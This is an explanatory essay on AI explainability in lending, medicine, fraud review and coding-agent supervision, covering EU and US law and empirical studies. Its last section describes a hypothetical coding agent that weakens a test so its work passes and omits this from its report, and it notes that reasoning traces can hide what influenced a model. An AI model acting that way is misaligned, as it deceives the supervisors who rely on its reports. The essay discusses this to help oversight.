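The law makes judges and officials explain themselves partly because having to write down reasons makes them decide more carefully. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) argues that a post hoc explanation can't have this effect, because the model has already produced its output and nobody reconsiders it. According to the paper, such explanations are good at strengthening the authority of whoever made the decision, which helps the bank more than it helps Ana.

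### Finding the nearest counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues turn the search for a counterfactual into a calculation:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'),\qquad d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Here *x* is Ana's real application, *x′* is an altered one, *f(x′)* is the score the altered one would get, and *y′* is 440, the score she needs. The first term penalises an altered application that misses the target, and the second, *d*, penalises one that is very different from the real application. In practice, a program finds the best *x′* for one value of *λ* and then raises *λ* until the score is close enough to the target. Ana's best altered application is 1.25 points short of 440 when *λ* is 0.01 and about a hundredth of a point short when *λ* is 1.

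Dividing by the median absolute deviation, or MAD, makes it possible to compare changes in money with changes in years. It measures how far a typical applicant is from the middle value. Suppose it is 10,000 for income, 10,000 for debt, 1 for late payments and 3 for years in a job. Ana then has at least five ways to reach 440:

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Owe 32,500 instead of 40,000 | 0.75 |
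| Have one late payment instead of two | 1.00 |
| Earn 50,000 and owe 35,000 | 1.00 |
| Earn 60,000 instead of 45,000 | 1.50 |
| Have 14 years in her job instead of eight | 2.00 |

The calculation selects the first change. But if applicants' debts varied less, with a MAD of 5,000, the distance for that change would double to 1.50 and the calculation would select the late payment instead. The reason in Ana's letter would change even though her application and the model had not.

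Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals. That helps, but a bank might still leave out the one about late payments that it recorded by mistake. A counterfactual also doesn't bind the bank to its current cut-off. If the bank raises the cut-off to 450 before Ana applies again, she will need to reduce her debt to 30,000 to be approved.

Counterfactuals can also provide evidence of discrimination, but not of its absence. If Ana would have got the loan as a man, the model must use her sex or something else the bank changed along with it. But a letter that mentions only her debt doesn't rule out that her sex played a part.

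### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law allows it or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person bring in a human, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

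Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions one only in its introductory recitals. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and claimed its trade secrets protected the rest.

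The court held that she has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court added that it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, an approach close to the one Wachter and colleagues proposed.

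The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. The Austrian court saw clear signs that the agency's information was untrue, because it showed the woman to have very good credit, while the real assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. She could notice the contradiction because she knew the operator had refused her. If the agency had sent her a false explanation that fitted the refusal, she would have had nothing to compare it with.

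An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the agency to disclose much more: her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice didn't grant her all of this. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could therefore no longer apply its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

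Under this arrangement, Ana gets an explanation she can understand, and an authority that can see the model checks whether it is true. But somebody has to bring the case to the authority first. Ana can check her own data herself, because the GDPR also gives her access to it. She could then discover that it lists two late payments she never made.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a decision can fall outside it when a human takes part. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A lending decision may still fall outside the article if a loan officer really weighs each case.

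The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. They were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act partly fills that gap. *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk, official text as amended in July 2026) says people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must significantly affect them in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where no other EU law gives this right, so it matters most when a person such as Ana's loan officer makes the final decision.

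AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly and stay aware of automation bias.

The Act counts credit scoring as high-risk, but much of it doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the main duties because standards and national authorities weren't ready. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the old and new dates:

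| Duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14 | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it, and the general starting date was 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. A bank could argue that the article has nothing to apply to until then.

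Ana might have to wait even longer. For high-risk systems already in use when those rules start, the amended Act applies only if someone significantly changes their design. Under that wording, a bank that introduces a credit model in 2027 and never significantly changes its design could avoid Article 86 indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

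In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a federation of more than 40 consumer groups, asks for guidelines under which people would first get an explanation and then use it to complain to a regulator. A company that thinks it owes no explanation would have to say why. BEUC also expects explanations to help people spot biased data or missing human oversight. A company can easily disclose whether a human reviewed a case, but explaining a single refusal will rarely expose biased data.

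### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B have required US lenders that turn someone down to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets the applicant get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it.

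The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to disclose their actual reasons for denying credit, even if the applicant can't see how those reasons relate to creditworthiness. But lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so Ana's letter could list only "existing debt" and "late payments".

The commentary allows lenders to pick the principal reasons in more than one way. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or it may compare the applicant with those who only just passed. Ana lost the most points for debt compared with the average applicant, but compared with someone who only just passed, such as Ben, she lost points only for late payments. A letter based on the first comparison would give debt as the main reason and a letter based on the second would leave it out, though both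 would be accurate.

In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars warning lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse giving vague reasons. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on any particular circular.

State law is less settled. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 covering areas such as lending and hiring. It would require organisations to give the main reasons for unfavourable decisions, let people correct their data and offer an appeal. Legislators later delayed its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025 a presidential order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so Colorado's current rules may differ from those described here.

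### When the bank writes the evidence

These laws all rely on the company to explain its own decision, and the company also chooses the method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six attribution methods on data that included credit and criminal records. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order and even in which direction. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 84% had often encountered such disagreements. Practitioners mostly resolved them with rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, because no accepted test shows which method is right.

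A company can also mislead on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that decided by race or sex but could make LIME and SHAP, the two most popular attribution methods, attribute the decisions to harmless features. LIME was easier to fool. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues produced simple rules that matched most of an unfair model's decisions but looked much fairer than the model. A company could present such rules as the reasons for its decisions. These experiments show that deception is possible, but not how often companies attempt it.

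Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that such explanations are unsuitable when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. They argue that a complicated model has many possible explanations and no agreed correct one, so the provider can get the explanation that suits it by choosing the method, its settings and the comparison group. The recipient can't test the explanation without access to the model, and an examiner with access doesn't need the explanation because they can test the model directly. Bordt, Finck and colleagues accept that explanations can help when both sides want the same thing, as when developers debug their own model.

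An explanation is useful even to a regulator who can run a bank's model, because it commits the bank to a claim that can be checked. If the bank tells Ana, a rejected applicant, in a letter that she would have got the loan with debts of 32,500, the regulator can check this by running the model once. It could do the same for 300 such letters chosen at random. If every claim held, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the bank's letters were false.

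But that check would catch only false statements, so a bank could pass it and still always choose the true reason least awkward for itself. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set the method and the comparison group in advance, or require the bank to report several reasons chosen by a fixed rule.

### Testing the model itself

The main alternative is an audit, in which an outsider examines the model's decisions. The simplest test is to submit the same application twice and change only the applicant's sex. Ana's bank would pass, because its formula doesn't use sex. But suppose women who apply there have on average spent four fewer years in their current job than men, because more of them have taken career breaks. The formula then gives women 20 fewer points on average. An auditor would find this by comparing scores across thousands of applicants, but no individual letter would reveal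 it.

A gap like this can be lawful if the lender can justify it, so the auditor would also check whether years in a job predict repayment. If they predict it only because of the civil servants in the bank's old data, the bank would have trouble defending those 20 points.

How much an auditor finds depends on how much the company lets them see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss problems they could find with access to the model's internals and to records of how the company built it. A company might also show auditors one model and use another on its customers. Auditors can guard against this by picking real past decisions and checking that the model they were given reproduces them, provided the company has kept the records that Doshi-Velez and colleagues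 call for.

Under the AI Omnibus, national bodies that enforce rights such as non-discrimination will be able to obtain documents about an AI system through the regulator that supervises it, which must request them from the company if necessary. A company that gives the EU's AI Office misleading information in reply to a request can be fined. Such penalties make it riskier to give a false explanation, but they don't make false explanations easier to detect.

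Rudin's answer is to use a model that people can read. If the bank published its formula, Ana could recalculate her 410, and a consumer group could argue in public that 4 points per thousand of debt is too harsh. The bank could no longer avoid scrutiny by choosing among explanation methods. It would still have to explain the result in plain words under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, and somebody would still need data on many applicants to discover the effect of career breaks, because the formula alone doesn't show whom it harms.

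### Who takes the blame

Suppose the clerical error is discovered after Ana has lost the house she wanted to buy. The bank points out that its loan officer saw the attribution table, including the row for late payments, and signed the refusal anyway. The explanation makes it look as if the officer understood the decision and made it.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over the system. She compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close, but operators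 took it to mean that the valve was closed, when in fact it was stuck open. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the display had misled them.

An attribution table can mislead in a similar way. It shows that the formula counted two late payments, but an officer can easily take it to mean that Ana paid late twice. Whether the officer deserves blame depends on what she could have done. If she handles 40 applications in an eight-hour day, she has 12 minutes for each, and checking an account's history might take 10. If her manager also questions every refusal she overturns, the bank has made her responsible for decisions without giving her the time or freedom to correct them.

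The AI Act may not correct this. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for placing the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias mainly on the companies that provide AI systems. Automation bias also depends on the work setting, which providers don't control, and the duty will be hard to enforce, according to the paper. A warning on the officer's screen might satisfy the duty without giving her any more time. The Omnibus also softened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations now have to take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

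Explanations can shift blame further from the people who built the system. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that when a system gives reasons, people may come to see it as responsible for its own decisions, which hides the developers' role. They may also blame the person affected by the decision, because an explanation seems to give that person control. If the bank has told Ana that debts of 32,500 would have been low enough for approval, a second refusal can look like her fault for not paying them down, even if the late payments were not hers.

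## How needs differ between users and applications

Ana, her loan officer and the bank's developer could each need a different explanation of her score of 410. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) turned such needs into a list of questions that users might ask about an AI, and used it to interview 20 designers of AI products. Ana might ask *why* she scored 410, which a feature attribution would answer. If she asks *why not* her, when Ben got a loan, she needs a comparison with Ben. If she asks *what if* she paid off 5,000 of her debt, the bank can rerun the formula and tell her that her score would rise to 430, which is still too low. She might also ask *how reliable* the score is. The bank would need the repayment records of similar borrowers to answer that, because the formula doesn't show how accurate its scores are.

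*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) matches types of question with techniques that can answer them, so designers can start from what users ask instead of from whichever technique they already have.

People who ask the same question may need different answers because they know different things. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) sorts people by their knowledge and aims, since a label such as "expert" is too coarse. It distinguishes formal knowledge, gained from study; instrumental knowledge, gained from use; and personal knowledge, gained from experience. A person can have any of these about machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider setting. For example, a bank customer may know nothing about machine learning but know better than anyone at the bank whether she paid late.

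The framework also breaks long-term goals into shorter-term objectives and specific tasks. Ana's goal might be to buy a house, her objective to overturn the refusal, and her task to compare the bank's record of her payments with her own statements. For that task, a list of dates is more useful than any attribution.

The table applies these ideas to five kinds of user. The times are rough.

| User | Decision | Time available | Question | Suitable evidence |
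|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How to change the model | Days | What causes this fault? | Results for groups of cases, and reruns with altered inputs |
| Clinician | Diagnosis or treatment | Seconds to minutes | Is the AI right about this patient? | A marked finding to inspect, and the AI's record on similar patients |
| Fraud analyst | Accept or decline a payment | Minutes | What is suspicious here? | Facts to verify, such as a new delivery address, and the sum at risk |
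| Loan applicant | Contest, reapply or give up | Weeks | Why me, and what can I do? | The data the bank used, its main reasons, and changes that would be enough |
| Supervisor of a coding agent | Accept the work or send it back | Minutes to hours | Does it work, and what else did the agent do? | The changed code, independent tests, and a record of the agent's actions |

Much of the variation comes from whether users can check the answer, how soon they learn the outcome and who pays for a mistake:

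| User | Can they check the answer? | When does the outcome appear? | Who bears an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, by rerunning the model | Minutes for a test, years for a loan | People the model misjudges |
| Clinician | Sometimes, by looking again or ordering a test | Hours to years | The patient |
| Fraud analyst | Rarely | Often weeks later, and perhaps never for a declined payment | The shop or an honest customer |
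| Loan applicant | Only the data about herself | Never, if the bank refuses | The applicant |
| Supervisor of a coding agent | Often, by running the code | Minutes for some faults, months for others | The company and its customers |

Users who can check an answer need evidence that lets them check it quickly, while users who can't need the AI's track record on similar cases. If someone else would suffer the consequences of an error, the user may need a rule or a colleague to make sure they check.

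### A biased model in hospital

Medicine has the most experiments on professional users. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 randomly chosen participants saw the AI's predictions with explanations, and the other 231 saw only the predictions. The explanations marked parts of an image.

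A sound model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with working unaided. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them (the figure Afroogh et al. cite). The explanations therefore probably didn't cause the fall, and the difference of about two points could easily be chance.

One possible reason is that clinicians don't turn to the explanation when they need it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care physicians who made prescribing decisions before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they seem to have noticed something odd, but they didn't look longer at the explanations accompanying the unsafe ones. Physicians' ratings of how useful the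 explanations were also had no relation to how much attention they gave them, which is another reason to distrust satisfaction surveys.

### Patients and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that gave similar kinds of explanation to different groups. In one, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in a photograph. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an older language model that can read images.

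The table shows how much the AI changed the public's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What the public saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| … with a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| … with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| … with a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as would be expected if people were deferring to it. Written explanations came out ahead overall because the AI was right about 10 of every 12 pictures, although the differences in the last column could be chance. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects held for other models, written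 explanations would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. These figures also count all errors equally, although missing a melanoma is far worse than sending someone to have a harmless mole checked.

The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) adds that non-experts often found vague or generic reasons more convincing.

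The physicians responded differently. Their first choice of diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and the AI raised this by about 21 percentage points. They gained most from the prediction alone and least from the written explanation, but the 8-point difference could be due to chance. Their accuracy hardly fell when the AI was wrong. Lead author Orson Xu concludes in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner."

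The evidence about beginners is stronger than the evidence about experts. The physicians were right only about one time in nine, so a wrong prediction could hardly have lowered their accuracy, however much they deferred to it. Xu and his co-authors also gave medical students the same task, and a larger share of the students got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. The students may have deferred to the AI, or they may just know less about skin disease. Physicians could be swayed too. When they saw the AI's suggestion and written explanation before making their own judgement, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points.

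Other studies don't support a simple rule that experts should get predictions without explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone, and the gain was unrelated to their experience. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap, so adding the heatmap made no clear difference. The review rated only eight of its studies at low risk of bias.

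Users' expertise also affects how much AI advice can help them. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians with 106 radiologists. The radiologists were already right about most cases, so advice of any kind could not help them much.

Even people in the same job can respond differently to explanations. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports a study in which ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from images. Seeing the AI's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations helped some of the sonographers and made others less accurate, a difference that a hospital would miss if it looked only at the average.

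### Clinicians who ignore good advice

The biased-model experiment makes following bad advice look like the main danger. Several recent studies find that clinicians more often ignore good advice.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), reanalysed four studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's, and could then change their own. The paper reports a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, although the groups it describes add up to 314 clinicians.

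| | Knee MRI | Heart tracings | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 12 | 21 | 7 | 274 |
| AI's accuracy | 80% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Diagnoses changed after AI support | 6% | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| Rejecting correct advice, compared with accepting it | 6.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

The last row gives a ratio of odds for cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right. A ratio above 1 means that clinicians kept their wrong diagnosis more often than they switched. The radiologists reading knee scans hardly ever switched, while the seven orthopaedists reading spine X-rays usually accepted the AI's correction.

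Campagner and colleagues report that reliance was appropriate in only 51% of decisions overall. When the clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the measure counts the decision as appropriate only if the clinician becomes more confident, so the figure doesn't mean that clinicians got half the cases wrong. The loan officer described earlier made 18 correct switches and 7 correct refusals in 100 applications, and agreed with a correct model in 56 others, so she ended up with 81 right. If seeing the model's answers never changed her confidence, this measure would put her appropriate reliance at 25%. If her confidence rose in all 56 of those cases, and fell in the six where she and the model were both wrong, it would be 87%.

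They also conclude that explanations made reliance worse in the knee and heart studies, but both comparisons have problems. In the heart-tracing study, people saw the advice before the explanation. Novices changed 25% of their diagnoses after the advice and only 5% after the explanation, probably because most of those willing to switch had already done so. In addition, a cardiologist wrote the explanations and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or irrelevant.

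For half of the knee scans, the AI's advice came with a heatmap. Specialists agreed with the AI slightly less often on those scans (70% against 73%), and when they did agree, they were wrong about twice as often. Only 12 radiologists took part, and the scans with heatmaps may have been harder. Campagner and colleagues warn against generalising because they did not correct for the many comparisons they made.

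*Calibrating Reliance* also finds that neglecting good advice is the more common problem, based on over 300 medical professionals in six settings. Those settings include the same four types of examination and probably many of the same people, so this isn't independent confirmation.

A larger trial studied explanations of an AI's predictions about bleeding in the brain. Yesil (2026) describes the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported what is evidently the same trial in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised clinicians and trainees each read 50 head scans in three separate sessions, one without AI, one with the AI's prediction, and one with the prediction and marks on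 the scan. The AI was right on 80% of the scans.

When the AI was right, its marked predictions multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. This would raise the accuracy of a clinician who is otherwise right 80% of the time to about 88%. But the figure includes the benefit of the prediction itself and leaves out the scans where the AI was wrong, so it doesn't measure what the marks add. Gaube and her co-authors report that the marks made clinicians less likely to reject correct advice and improved diagnosis, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding. The marks didn't clearly save time.

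The trial also found that rejecting correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice. Which does more harm depends partly on the AI's accuracy. If 40 of 50 predictions are right, a clinician who rejects 10% of the right ones and follows 30% of the wrong ones makes four mistakes by rejecting correct advice and three by following wrong advice. If only 25 are right, the same habits produce 2.5 and 7.5 mistakes. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate the AI is on its own patients before it can tell which habit to discourage.

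### Clinical testing or explanation

Some writers conclude that medicine should rely on testing AI instead of explaining it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London compares AI to drugs, as Afroogh and his co-authors also do. He thinks doctors should judge AI by whether careful testing has shown it to be accurate.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that, for an individual patient, a heatmap may show that a model used the right part of a lung image but not what it detected there. The doctor has to guess the reason and will tend to assume a sensible one. Ghassemi and colleagues would use explanations to examine a model's general behaviour and rely on thorough validation to protect patients. Jabbour's results support their main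 point, since explanations failed when patients most needed protection.

A common reply is that models are less stable than drugs, because a model may lose accuracy when the scanner or the mix of patients changes, while a tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital. Hospitals can address this by testing the model locally and repeatedly, so the instability is a reason for more validation.

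A harder objection to answer is that validation gives an average, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of telling users how well an AI performs, in a study of 272 people. Users made better decisions when they were shown how the AI had done on similar past cases, especially when it was confident but wrong, but not when they were told its overall accuracy. The users whose decisions improved didn't report understanding the system any better.

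This kind of evidence comes from validation, but the doctor sees it case by case, like an explanation. It needs enough past cases with known outcomes, so it is least available for rare diseases. Somebody also has to decide which cases count as similar. If a model fails on patients with a metal implant and the system matches patients only by age and symptoms, the model's record on "similar" patients will look reassuring even when the patient has an implant.

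Testing the model alone also isn't enough. Even a much better AI could have helped the knee scan radiologists little, because they ignored most of its corrections. Two of the three departments in the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied did much the same. A trial should therefore test clinicians working with the AI, and it can also test the explanation. A heatmap that improves diagnoses in such a trial is worth using, whether or not anyone can say how faithful it is. London's standard would then apply to the explanation as well as to the model.

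### Fraud review

Fraud analysts work faster than most doctors and have less information to review. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes a real system for online shops in which a model scores each payment for risk. Analysts see only the uncertain cases, along with details such as the delivery address and billing email, and accept or decline each payment.

When a model handles the clear-cut payments and leaves the rest to an analyst, explanations are of limited use because they describe only uncertain predictions. An attribution might show that a new email address raised the estimated risk and a familiar delivery address lowered it, but the analyst can already see both facts on the screen.

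The 2021 experiment tested explanations on analysts using this system. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the real job. It found no evidence that any of the three popular explanation methods it tested added value, and its conclusions differed drastically from those of the earlier experiment.

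How researchers count mistakes is one choice that can reverse a result. Suppose analysts review 100 payments. Accepting a fraudulent one costs the shop 1,000, and declining a genuine one costs it 10 in lost profit:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds accepted | 2 | 4 |
| Genuine payments declined | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 88 | 92 |
| Cost to the shop | 2,100 | 4,040 |

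Explanations make these analysts more accurate, so a researcher who reported only accuracy would recommend them, even though they nearly double the shop's losses. The table leaves out the harm to an honest customer who can't buy a present in time, because the shop doesn't pay for it.

Finding no evidence of a benefit doesn't prove that there was none. A gain as small as Haag's pooled average would be hard to detect with the number of specialist analysts that most companies employ. But a company only needs to know whether explanations are worthwhile for its own work. It can run the comparison with its own analysts and costs, and drop the explanations if the benefit doesn't justify the time spent reading them.

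### Supervising a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests its own work with little help. Its supervisor can run the result, an advantage that a loan officer lacks. But she has more to check, because the agent may produce hundreds of lines of code rather than a single score.

Suppose the bank's developer asks an agent to fix the fault that put two false late payments on Ana's record. An hour later, the agent reports that it has corrected a comparison between two dates and that all the tests pass. This explanation can be true and still leave out something important, since the agent may have made the tests pass by weakening one of them. Its reasoning trace might mention this, but the planted-hint experiments show that a trace can also omit what influenced a model.

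The developer can get better evidence without asking the agent for more reasons. She can read the changed lines, including any changes to the tests. She can run the new code on Ana's account, where the late payments should disappear, and on the account of someone who actually paid late, where they should remain. She needs a log recorded by the computer to see what the agent did along the way, because a summary by the agent has the same weakness as its report.

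If agents deliver ten changes a day and each takes 45 minutes to check properly, checking fills seven and a half hours. By the reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues, the reviewer should spend that time where a fault is likely or would do the most harm, so she should fully check a change to payment records but not a change to a button's colour. The agent's explanation can help her navigate the code, as long as she doesn't rely on it to choose which files to open.

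A supervisor has to make some decisions before an AI agent finishes its work. If the agent asks for permission to delete duplicate payment records, a list showing each record beside its supposed duplicate gives her something to check, which the statement "these are duplicates" does not. A backup limits the damage if she misses a mistake. An explanation is most useful before an action that nobody can undo, which is also when a supervisor with a queue of requests is most tempted to click "approve".

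A supervisor may also come to trust an agent after weeks of good work. The students who argued with GPT-4.5 became much easier to mislead after learning it had been right four times. Checking less is reasonable if the new task resembles the old ones. But fifty good changes to the bank's website are weak evidence of how the agent will handle payment records, so the supervisor would do better to track its results separately for each kind of work.
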